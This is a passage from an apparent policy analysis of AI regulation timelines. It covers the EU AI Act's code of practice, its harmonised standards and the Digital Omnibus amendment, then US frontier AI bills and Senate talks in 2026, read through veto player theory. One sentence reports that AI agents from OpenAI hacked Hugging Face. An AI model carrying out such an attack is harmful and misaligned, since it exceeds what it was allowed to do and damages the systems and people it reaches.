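| Final code | Early May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |

The timetable held until the new year. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came about three weeks late, and the experts wrote in it that they still needed more time for consultation and deliberation. The final code was about ten weeks late, so a job planned for nine months took a little over eleven.

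The safety chapter, which applies only to the few companies whose models may pose systemic risk, seems to have changed more in structure than in subject matter. The first draft consisted of goals, measures and sub-measures. The experts reorganised the second around objectives, commitments and measures, and added some examples of performance indicators, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third draft had 16 safety commitments (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists 12 commitments in the final code, 10 of them on safety.

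The drop from 16 commitments to ten is poor evidence that the rules became weaker, since the experts could merge commitments without removing any requirements. The second and third drafts both covered the main duties that the Act places on these companies, and a code that left one out would have failed the Commission's assessment.

The Commission found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Board, which represents the 27 national governments, made its own assessment. To guard against deadlock, the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

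Almost none of the 1,400 participants were veto players. They could object, but they could not stop the experts from finishing the text, and only the Commission and the Board had a formal say in whether it was good enough. The large developers had some informal power, because a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been of little use. But consulting so many people added only the time needed to hear them and revise the text.

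Because the code was late, companies had about three weeks to study it before the duties began, instead of the three months they had been promised. The duties still began on time, but the AI Office said that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet fulfilled every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission could not fine model makers until 2 August 2026 in any case.

### Technical standards for high-risk systems

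The Act's high-risk rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. They mostly concern how AI is used, so they are not strictly frontier rules, although a frontier developer that sells a hiring tool would have to follow them. The Act sets general requirements for these systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the specifics to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

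A harmonised standard has more legal force than the code of practice. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, took on this work. Their members are national standards bodies from 34 countries (Euronews, 2025). In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, which experts join through their national bodies. A working group drafts each standard until it reaches consensus, meaning general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points. This is less demanding than unanimity, but a determined group can still hold up a draft for a long time. Once the working group agrees, the national bodies put the draft out for public comment (the enquiry) and normally hold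 a formal vote on the revised text.

The European Commission has little control over how the standards are drafted. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it described standard-setting as private, market-driven and based on consensus. Seven of its officials were registered with the committee as observers, who could advise but not vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, but it cannot rewrite one. In Tsebelis's terms, it is a veto player at the last stage and has given up the agenda setter's power over the text.

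The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, a year before the Council adopted the Act, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Commission lists ten areas in which it asked for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. In 2025 it replaced the request and moved the deadline to August 2026. These dates come from the committee's presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The first high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, so even standards that met the new deadline would have left companies no time to apply them.

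The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that makers of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline, and announced it that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then, ten weeks had passed since the original starting date for the high-risk duties, and most of the other standards had not yet appeared.

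Drafting took most of the time. The committee took about 29 months from the first request to get this standard ready for public comment, and the remaining stages took almost another year. The delay in these later stages was largely structural, because public comment, approval and the Commission's review have to follow one another.

It is harder to say how much of the drafting time went into reaching consensus. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote in 2024 that agreeing on which new standards to write, and what each should cover, had tested "the limits of decision-making processes" and caused delay. Smith, a standards specialist who has followed the work closely, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and the rules for taking part.

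But the task would have been difficult even for a single author. The committee told national officials that these standards were the first of their kind and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. It could not simply adopt the existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission concluded that the standard's concept of risk differed from the Act's. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

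In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and decided to skip the formal vote on any standard whose enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

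These changes suggest that the two bodies thought their normal procedure took longer than necessary. Several committee members objected that the shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. EN 18286 appeared nine months later, but it was already about to go out for public comment when the boards made their decision, so its appearance is not good evidence that the drafting group worked.

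### Wide consultation compared with drafting by consensus

The code and the standards make a useful comparison because they belong to the same law, and their first deadlines were only days apart.

| | Code of practice | Standards for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | 13 experts chosen by the AI Office | Working groups of experts sent by national bodies |
| What other participants can do | Comment | Withhold agreement, and vote through their national body |
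| Who decides whether it is good enough | The Commission, with an assessment by the AI Board | The standards bodies, then the Commission |
| First deadline | Early May 2025 | April 2025 |
| Finished | 10 July 2025 | First standard on 12 July 2026 |
| Overrun | About ten weeks | More than 14 months for the first standard |
| Time from start to finish | About 12 months | About 38 months for the first standard |

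Both processes involved many people, so the number of participants alone does not explain the gap. The processes differed in how many participants had to agree, which fits veto player theory well.

But the code was also a single document for a small number of companies, while the standards had to cover ten areas and systems as different as exam-marking software and medical devices. Unlike the code, the standards had to be precise enough for an inspector to test a product against them. The comparison fits the view that the need for consensus caused much of the delay, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show how large its effect was.

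The Commission had a fallback for the standards, as it did for the code: it could have written "common specifications" itself, with similar legal effect. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned by the delay but was not planning to use this power, and that it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, as IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reported. The standards were therefore missing in August 2026 partly because the Commission chose to wait for the committee.

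### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. It would tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was in place, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

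Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and had broadly agreed on them before the trilogues began, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). They chose the latest dates the Commission's proposal would have allowed.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission makes its proposal | 19 November 2025 |
| Council adopts its position | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament adopts its position | 26 March 2026 |
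| Trilogue ends without agreement | 28 April 2026 |
| Negotiators reach agreement | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament approves the text | 16 June 2026 |
| Council adopts it | 29 June 2026 |
| Official Journal publishes it | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 |
| Original start of the first high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 |

The trilogue of 28 April failed over product safety law. Products such as toys, lifts and medical devices already have their own EU safety laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by one list of these laws, but apply to those covered by a second list only through the product laws themselves. Parliament wanted to move all the laws on the first list to the second so that manufacturers would have one set of rules to follow, but the Council resisted.

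The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal early the next morning, after about nine hours. They moved only the machinery law out of the twelve product laws on the first list. The laws on medical devices and radio equipment stayed where they were. Parliament also obtained a narrower definition of a safety component, and the Commission gained the power to switch off particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. By the number of laws moved, the result was closer to the Council's position, though that could change if the Commission uses its new power widely.

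### What changed for frontier models

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change any of the duties the Act placed on companies that make general-purpose models, from documenting their models to reporting serious incidents. It also kept the computing threshold and the fines the same.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
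| Fines for makers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI by 16 months for sensitive uses and by a year for products. The Commission still gained the power to fine the makers of frontier models in the week after the new law took effect, so it is misleading to say that the EU postponed its frontier AI rules.

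The Omnibus did simplify the approval of codes of practice. Under the original Act, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but only after a committee of national officials had voted on it. The Omnibus removed that option, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't need formal approval. The Commission now makes the final assessment of a code itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

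The Commission was already the only body that could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office now also has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a model's developer, or another company in the same group, builds on that model, such as the developer's own chatbot. National authorities keep control of some of these systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, banking and the courts. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

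For all these systems, the Office can inspect business premises, demand access to the AI, accept binding commitments from a company and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach has to ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Replacing as many as 27 enforcers with one should make enforcement more consistent, but an understaffed Office could delay every case. The law calls for the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff.

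### How the date of 2 August 2026 affected the bargaining

Failure to agree on the original Act would have left the EU with no AI law, whereas failure to agree in 2026 would have brought stricter rules into force. The high-risk duties were already law and would have started on 2 August without another vote.

In principle, this gave a strong position to anyone who wanted the duties to start on time, because a blocking minority in the Council or a majority in Parliament could have kept the old date by preventing agreement. In November 2023, the same rules had favoured the governments that opposed binding duties on models. By March 2026, however, both institutions had accepted a postponement, so supporters of the original date could not use their advantage.

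Both institutions preferred almost any compromise on product law to failure, which would have left the old date in place. In the spatial model, a status quo that both sides dislike produces a large winset, meaning a wide range of outcomes that both prefer to it. Each side could accept terms some way from its ideal, but each could also expect the other to do so, which gave both a reason to hold out. That would explain why negotiators who agreed on the law's main purpose failed to reach a deal on 28 April and settled nine days later.

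The legislators had little time to spare. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, after the old date, so the legislators shortened the period to three days. The law still had to be published by 30 July to take effect before the old date. Publication came 78 days after the agreement. At that pace, a deal after 13 May would have been too late, although Parliament and the Council could probably have hurried the final steps.

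In an announcement of its final vote, reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council said that the legislators had given this part of the package the "utmost priority" because of the August date. When Parliament announced the May deal, it said it was still working on changes to data protection law and a plan for digital business wallets. The Commission had also presented these proposals on 19 November, as part of the same package, but they had no such deadline. This rough comparison fits the idea that an approaching deadline speeds agreement, though changes to data protection law are probably more contentious, and large statistical studies are a better test.

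Amending the Act took just over eight months, compared with 39 months for the original, even though the same three institutions were involved and the voting rules were the same. An amendment is a smaller job, and the institutions already agreed on its main point. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large difference to the number of veto players, which had not changed.

The negotiations ran so close to the August deadline that, for the last few months, careful companies had to prepare for duties they expected to be postponed by 16 months. As techUK pointed out in May, the original dates remained legally binding until the new law was published.

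The deadline also affected what else went into the law. The Commission's proposal did not include a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Both institutions added the ban, and because they needed to pass the law by August, it became law within months. A separate proposal for it would probably have taken longer.

### The case for and against postponement

The official reasons for the postponement, set out in the amending law, are that standards and guidance were late, national authorities and certification arrangements were not ready, and starting in August 2026 would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified. When the deal was made, the European Commission said the new dates should allow the standards to be ready before the duties take effect.

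This argument is right on its central fact, that the first standard had no legal effect until October 2026. Every company with a high-risk system would therefore have had to interpret the Act's general requirements by itself in August. Large firms can pay lawyers to do that, but it would have been a serious burden for small ones. The timetable was also wrong from an early stage. In 2025 the Commission set the deadline for the standards in the same month that the duties were due to start, which left no time to prepare.

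Critics can reply that the EU rewarded lateness. National governments caused some of it by setting up their authorities late, and their ministers then voted in the Council to postpone the duties those authorities were supposed to enforce. Industry groups also pointed to official delays, but to argue that companies should get more time. Chamber of Progress, an American technology association, asked policymakers to give companies the "same breathing room" they had given themselves, according to IAPP.

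Some companies also have an incentive to delay the standards. They have experts on the committee that writes them and would benefit from a postponement, and the lack of standards was the main reason the deadlines were postponed. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission answered that, in a survey of the committee's working groups, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. The incentive does not prove that companies stalled, because the novelty and scale of the work could explain the delay on their own.

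The Commission's original proposal would have strengthened this incentive, because each month of delay in the standards could have postponed the duties by another month, up to the final dates. Fixed dates largely remove that problem, because the duties will start even if the standards are late again, unless the legislators pass another law.

The postponement also went further than the missing standards required. It covers the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those of the companies that make them. Public bodies, for example, will have to assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, but this assessment was not among the ten areas in which the Commission had asked for standards. The legislators could have let some of these duties start in August 2026, although many countries might have had no authority ready to enforce them.

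The postponement will let some systems avoid the requirements even after the new dates. The Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A hiring tool first sold in 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the old timetable. Now, if it goes on sale before 2 December that year, its maker can keep selling the same design without ever meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they went on sale before the duties began.

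## Frontier AI safety bills in the United States Congress, 2023 to 2026

When the European Commission gained the power to fine the makers of frontier models in August 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety. Congress had no deadline for passing one, and if it did nothing, companies would still have no federal duties in this area.

Congress had been discussing AI regulation for three years. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and his administration asked lawmakers to develop their own policies. In 2024, a bipartisan working group set up by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. The recommendation had little effect, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, and Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning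 to office.

Interest rose sharply in 2026. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Members of both parties responded with several bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the main ones.

### The route through Congress

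A bill normally starts in committee. In the House, the speaker refers it to every committee whose subject it touches. A committee that wants to advance the bill holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on it. The speaker and other leaders of the majority party then largely decide whether the whole House votes on it.

The Senate has its own committees, and its majority leader chooses which bills to bring up. Cloture, the vote to end debate, requires 60 votes, and a final vote on the bill follows. A bill goes to the president only if both chambers have passed the same text.

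Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill it has not passed by the end lapses. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce their unpassed bills, and committees will have to start again, however much support a bill has.

| Bill | Main provisions | Furthest point reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thune and Klobuchar's earlier bill | AI innovation and accountability | Cleared a Senate committee in the 2023–24 Congress, then lapsed |
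| Great American AI Act | Duties for frontier developers, a three-year limit on state laws, and much else | Discussion draft, which its authors then divided |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Referred to two House committees; one author was rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A way to shut down advanced systems | Introduced in the House |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's new bill | A duty to take reasonable precautions | Talks stalled without an agreed text |
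| AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch under the company's control | One senator blocked a fast-track request |
| AI Safety Board bill | Enforceable standards and early access to new models | One senator blocked a fast-track request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in both chambers |

### The Great American AI Act and its eight committees

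Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two more House members from each party joined them. The 269-page draft covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

The frontier rules would have applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed independent auditors to check every six months that they were following it. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Both the frontier rules and the limits on states would have expired after three years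 unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The limit on state laws drew immediate opposition. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, even though three Democrats had put their names to it.

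The draft was also so broad that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December.

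Splitting a bill lets its easier parts, such as research funding and teacher training, go ahead while another committee argues about frontier models. Eight committees can also work at the same time, and the Science Committee acted within two months of the draft's release, so the number of committees did not in itself slow every part of the package. The disadvantage for the sponsors is that a member who would have accepted frontier rules to get workforce programmes can now vote for the programmes alone.

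### The FRONTIER Act

The frontier rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that even this narrower bill went to two committees, Energy and Commerce first, and Science for the parts within its jurisdiction.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It imposes heavier duties on larger developers. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

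| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
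| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a great deal to the verifiers' judgement.

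Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even one that the developer uses only internally. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and then in federal court.

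Many of these duties would start well after enactment. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write the detailed rules and large developers at least a year to publish their first safety plans. If Trump had signed the bill the day it was introduced, the first plans would not have been due until July 2027.

The preemption clause, Section 9, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the use of AI and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The office's summary gives no expiry date for the clause, although in September Roll Call's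 *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described the preemption as lasting three years.

The agreement between Trahan and Obernolte began to break down after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both chambers. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

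The change affects the central term of the original bargain. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, had presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A federal minimum allows the patchwork to continue wherever a state wants stricter rules. The timing suggests that the election changed what Trahan could expect from waiting. In July a Democrat needed Republican support to bring any bill to a House vote, but from January Democrats will control which bills get a vote.

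### The Senate talks of September 2026

In the most promising Senate attempt, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were building on the bill they had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, joined them.

On 10 September, it seemed that lawmakers might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill the following week (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

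The negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to show the commerce secretary, on request, that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release, and limits on states' power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported these details based on accounts from a Senate aide and lobbyists.

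By 15 September Thune was publicly questioning whether the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a solution that would get a vote. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

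The senators' public statements point to two disagreements. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, while Cruz worried about giving the Commerce Department too much authority. Cruz also wanted federal rules to deal with state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks but had said she opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. An agreement with Klobuchar alone might therefore have won over few other Democrats.

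### Requests for unanimous consent

Two senators tried to use unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a committee stage, a debate or a recorded vote if nobody objects. This is useful for uncontroversial business, but it gives each of the 100 senators a veto.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate on 16 September. The bill would have required a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the country. Kennedy thought a larger AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such a broad mandate might reach search engines and medical software. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause more delay, according to *US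 Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026).

On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a similar request for a bill that did not yet have a number. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

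Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and said that he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that a federal law must also address state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

We can't tell from either objection how many senators supported the bill, because one opponent has the same effect as 99. The bills could still have gone through committee and a cloture vote. Warner could hardly have expected a new regulator to pass without a single objection, but the request did make Cruz state his terms in public, and they were close to the points in dispute in his talks with Klobuchar.

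### The White House accord

On the day Cruz objected, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of several other companies, including Microsoft, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

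The accord calls on companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside evaluator should then assess the safeguards, and a committee of the company's board should oversee the whole system. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

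The accord partly overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, which also relies on outside assessment. But the accord has no regulator to license the evaluators and no fines, so a company that ignores it risks little more than bad publicity.

The accord could still affect later legislation. A modest law can block a stronger one, as in the earlier worked example, and a voluntary accord may similarly make lawmakers who think it is good enough less willing to pass a law. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, praised the industry's principles after the meeting and did not commit to any legislation. For lawmakers who want binding duties, the accord hardly changes the status quo. It may even help them, since six companies have now accepted steps that, according to the document, Congress might one day write into law.

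### Two energy bills and the 60-vote rule

None of these frontier bills reached a cloture vote in September, so the effect of the 60-vote rule is easier to see in two energy bills.

The first bill dealt with the cost of supplying electricity to data centres. It would have required utility regulators to consider, though not to adopt, a standard under which large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reports that on 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance it, three votes short of the 60 it needed. A majority of senators voted to proceed, so in this case the 60-vote threshold did stop the bill.

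The opponents' reasons do not fit the simple spatial model well. In the model, someone who wants a strict rule should prefer a weak one to none, but Schumer and other Democrats said they opposed the bill because it was too weak and regulators could ignore it. They may have feared that a weak law would take the pressure off Congress to pass a mandatory one. The bill's sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was also in a close race for re-election, and passing the bill might have helped him. House Democrats had voted for the same measure almost unanimously, so the election seems at least as important as the bill's content.

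The second bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would change the federal permitting process and protect electricity customers from costs that data centres cause. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Amendments and a final vote were still to come.

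The same senators blocked one bill and advanced another less than six weeks later, both under the 60-vote threshold. That threshold stops bills that lack support from both parties, but energy legislation was still possible even in a bitterly divided Senate.

### Other explanations for the failure of 2026

The Senate talks produced no text to filibuster, but the 60-vote threshold may still have mattered indirectly. Republicans held 53 seats and needed at least seven Democrats to end debate, which gave Thune and Cruz a good reason to negotiate with Klobuchar. Under a simple majority rule, they could have written a bill that needed only Republican votes.

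Such a bill would probably not have passed. In 2025, a ban on state AI laws needed only a simple majority because it was part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were also divided over whether to regulate. Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted mandatory tests before release, while Paul objected even to a kill switch.

No AI safety bill came to a vote in the House before the election either, and the Senate's supermajority rule cannot explain that, because a House majority can pass a bill without the minority. Johnson said in September that companies could "self-police", and the House left for recess in the middle of the month, cancelling nearly two weeks of votes. A group of 107 Democrats asked him to call off the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

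Trump was at least as clearly opposed. He called the fear of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and said that existing powers over the companies were enough. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Even if the Senate negotiators had agreed on a bill, he would probably have vetoed it.

Johnson largely deferred to the White House on AI, according to the Associated Press. This looks like an example of Tsebelis's absorption rule, since a speaker who wants what the president wants does little to make a law harder to pass.

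In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that many Democrats also preferred to wait and legislate after the election, when they might have more control over the result. Asked whether Congress could pass a bill that year, Cantwell replied, "It's June." As in the bargaining models, a party that expects a stronger position soon has less reason to settle now. Democrats have since won new majorities, although they still face the same president.

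Past emergencies also suggest that the institutions alone don't explain the delay. The same two chambers passed rescue measures quickly in the financial crisis of 2008 and again in the COVID-19 pandemic, both times with a Republican president and Democrats in control of at least one chamber. Those laws show that Congress can move fast when the president and both parties' leaders want a law, although they mostly spent money in an emergency, which is easier to agree on than new duties for a growing industry. In 2026 the president and the speaker did not want a frontier AI law, which explains the lack of one better than the 60-vote rule does.

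### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats preparing to take over Congress disagree about who should write an AI bill. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed a select committee, a special panel that would bring the work together. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supports a joint committee of both chambers, because AI involves so many subjects.

Leaders of existing committees have been less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wants to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, has not endorsed the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to the Florida broadcaster WFTV. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against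 one to protect their jurisdictions, as Lau and colleagues report. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, has not said which side he is on.

A select committee would save time only if the existing committees gave up some of their power over AI bills. If the new panel could write a bill and send it straight to the floor, a package like the Great American AI Act would no longer need approval from as many as eight committees. If the panel could only hold hearings and make recommendations, the existing committees would keep their powers and the bill would pass through one more body. Committee chairs have little reason to give up power, so a panel that only advises seems more likely. Setting up a panel would also take time at the start of a Congress, when the majority is newest.

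### The votes needed in 2027

By 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Three House seats are missing from the count. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote for the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
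| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

If Democrats also take the three missing House seats, they will need 28 Republican votes there instead of 31. Each Democrat who votes against the bill adds one to the number of Republicans needed for cloture or an override.

If Trump is certain to veto a bill, the 60-vote rule makes no difference, because a bill with enough votes to override the veto has more than enough for cloture. The bill's supporters need four Republican senators if he will sign it, but 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans if he won't.

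Supporters may be able to win the votes of four Republican senators. Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz have all publicly supported some kind of federal rule on the most dangerous AI, but not the same one. Cruz wants to limit state laws, while Hawley is reluctant to give AI companies anything that looks like a victory. Overriding a veto looks much harder. In November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties combined, far fewer than the number of Republicans needed for an override in the House.

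Supporters could instead attach frontier rules to a bill that the president wants to sign. In November lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from Johnson and Jeffries. The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images became law similarly, as part of a measure that had to pass by August. Rules that would fail on their own could pass as part of a defence bill if the president wanted the rest of the bill more than he disliked the rules.

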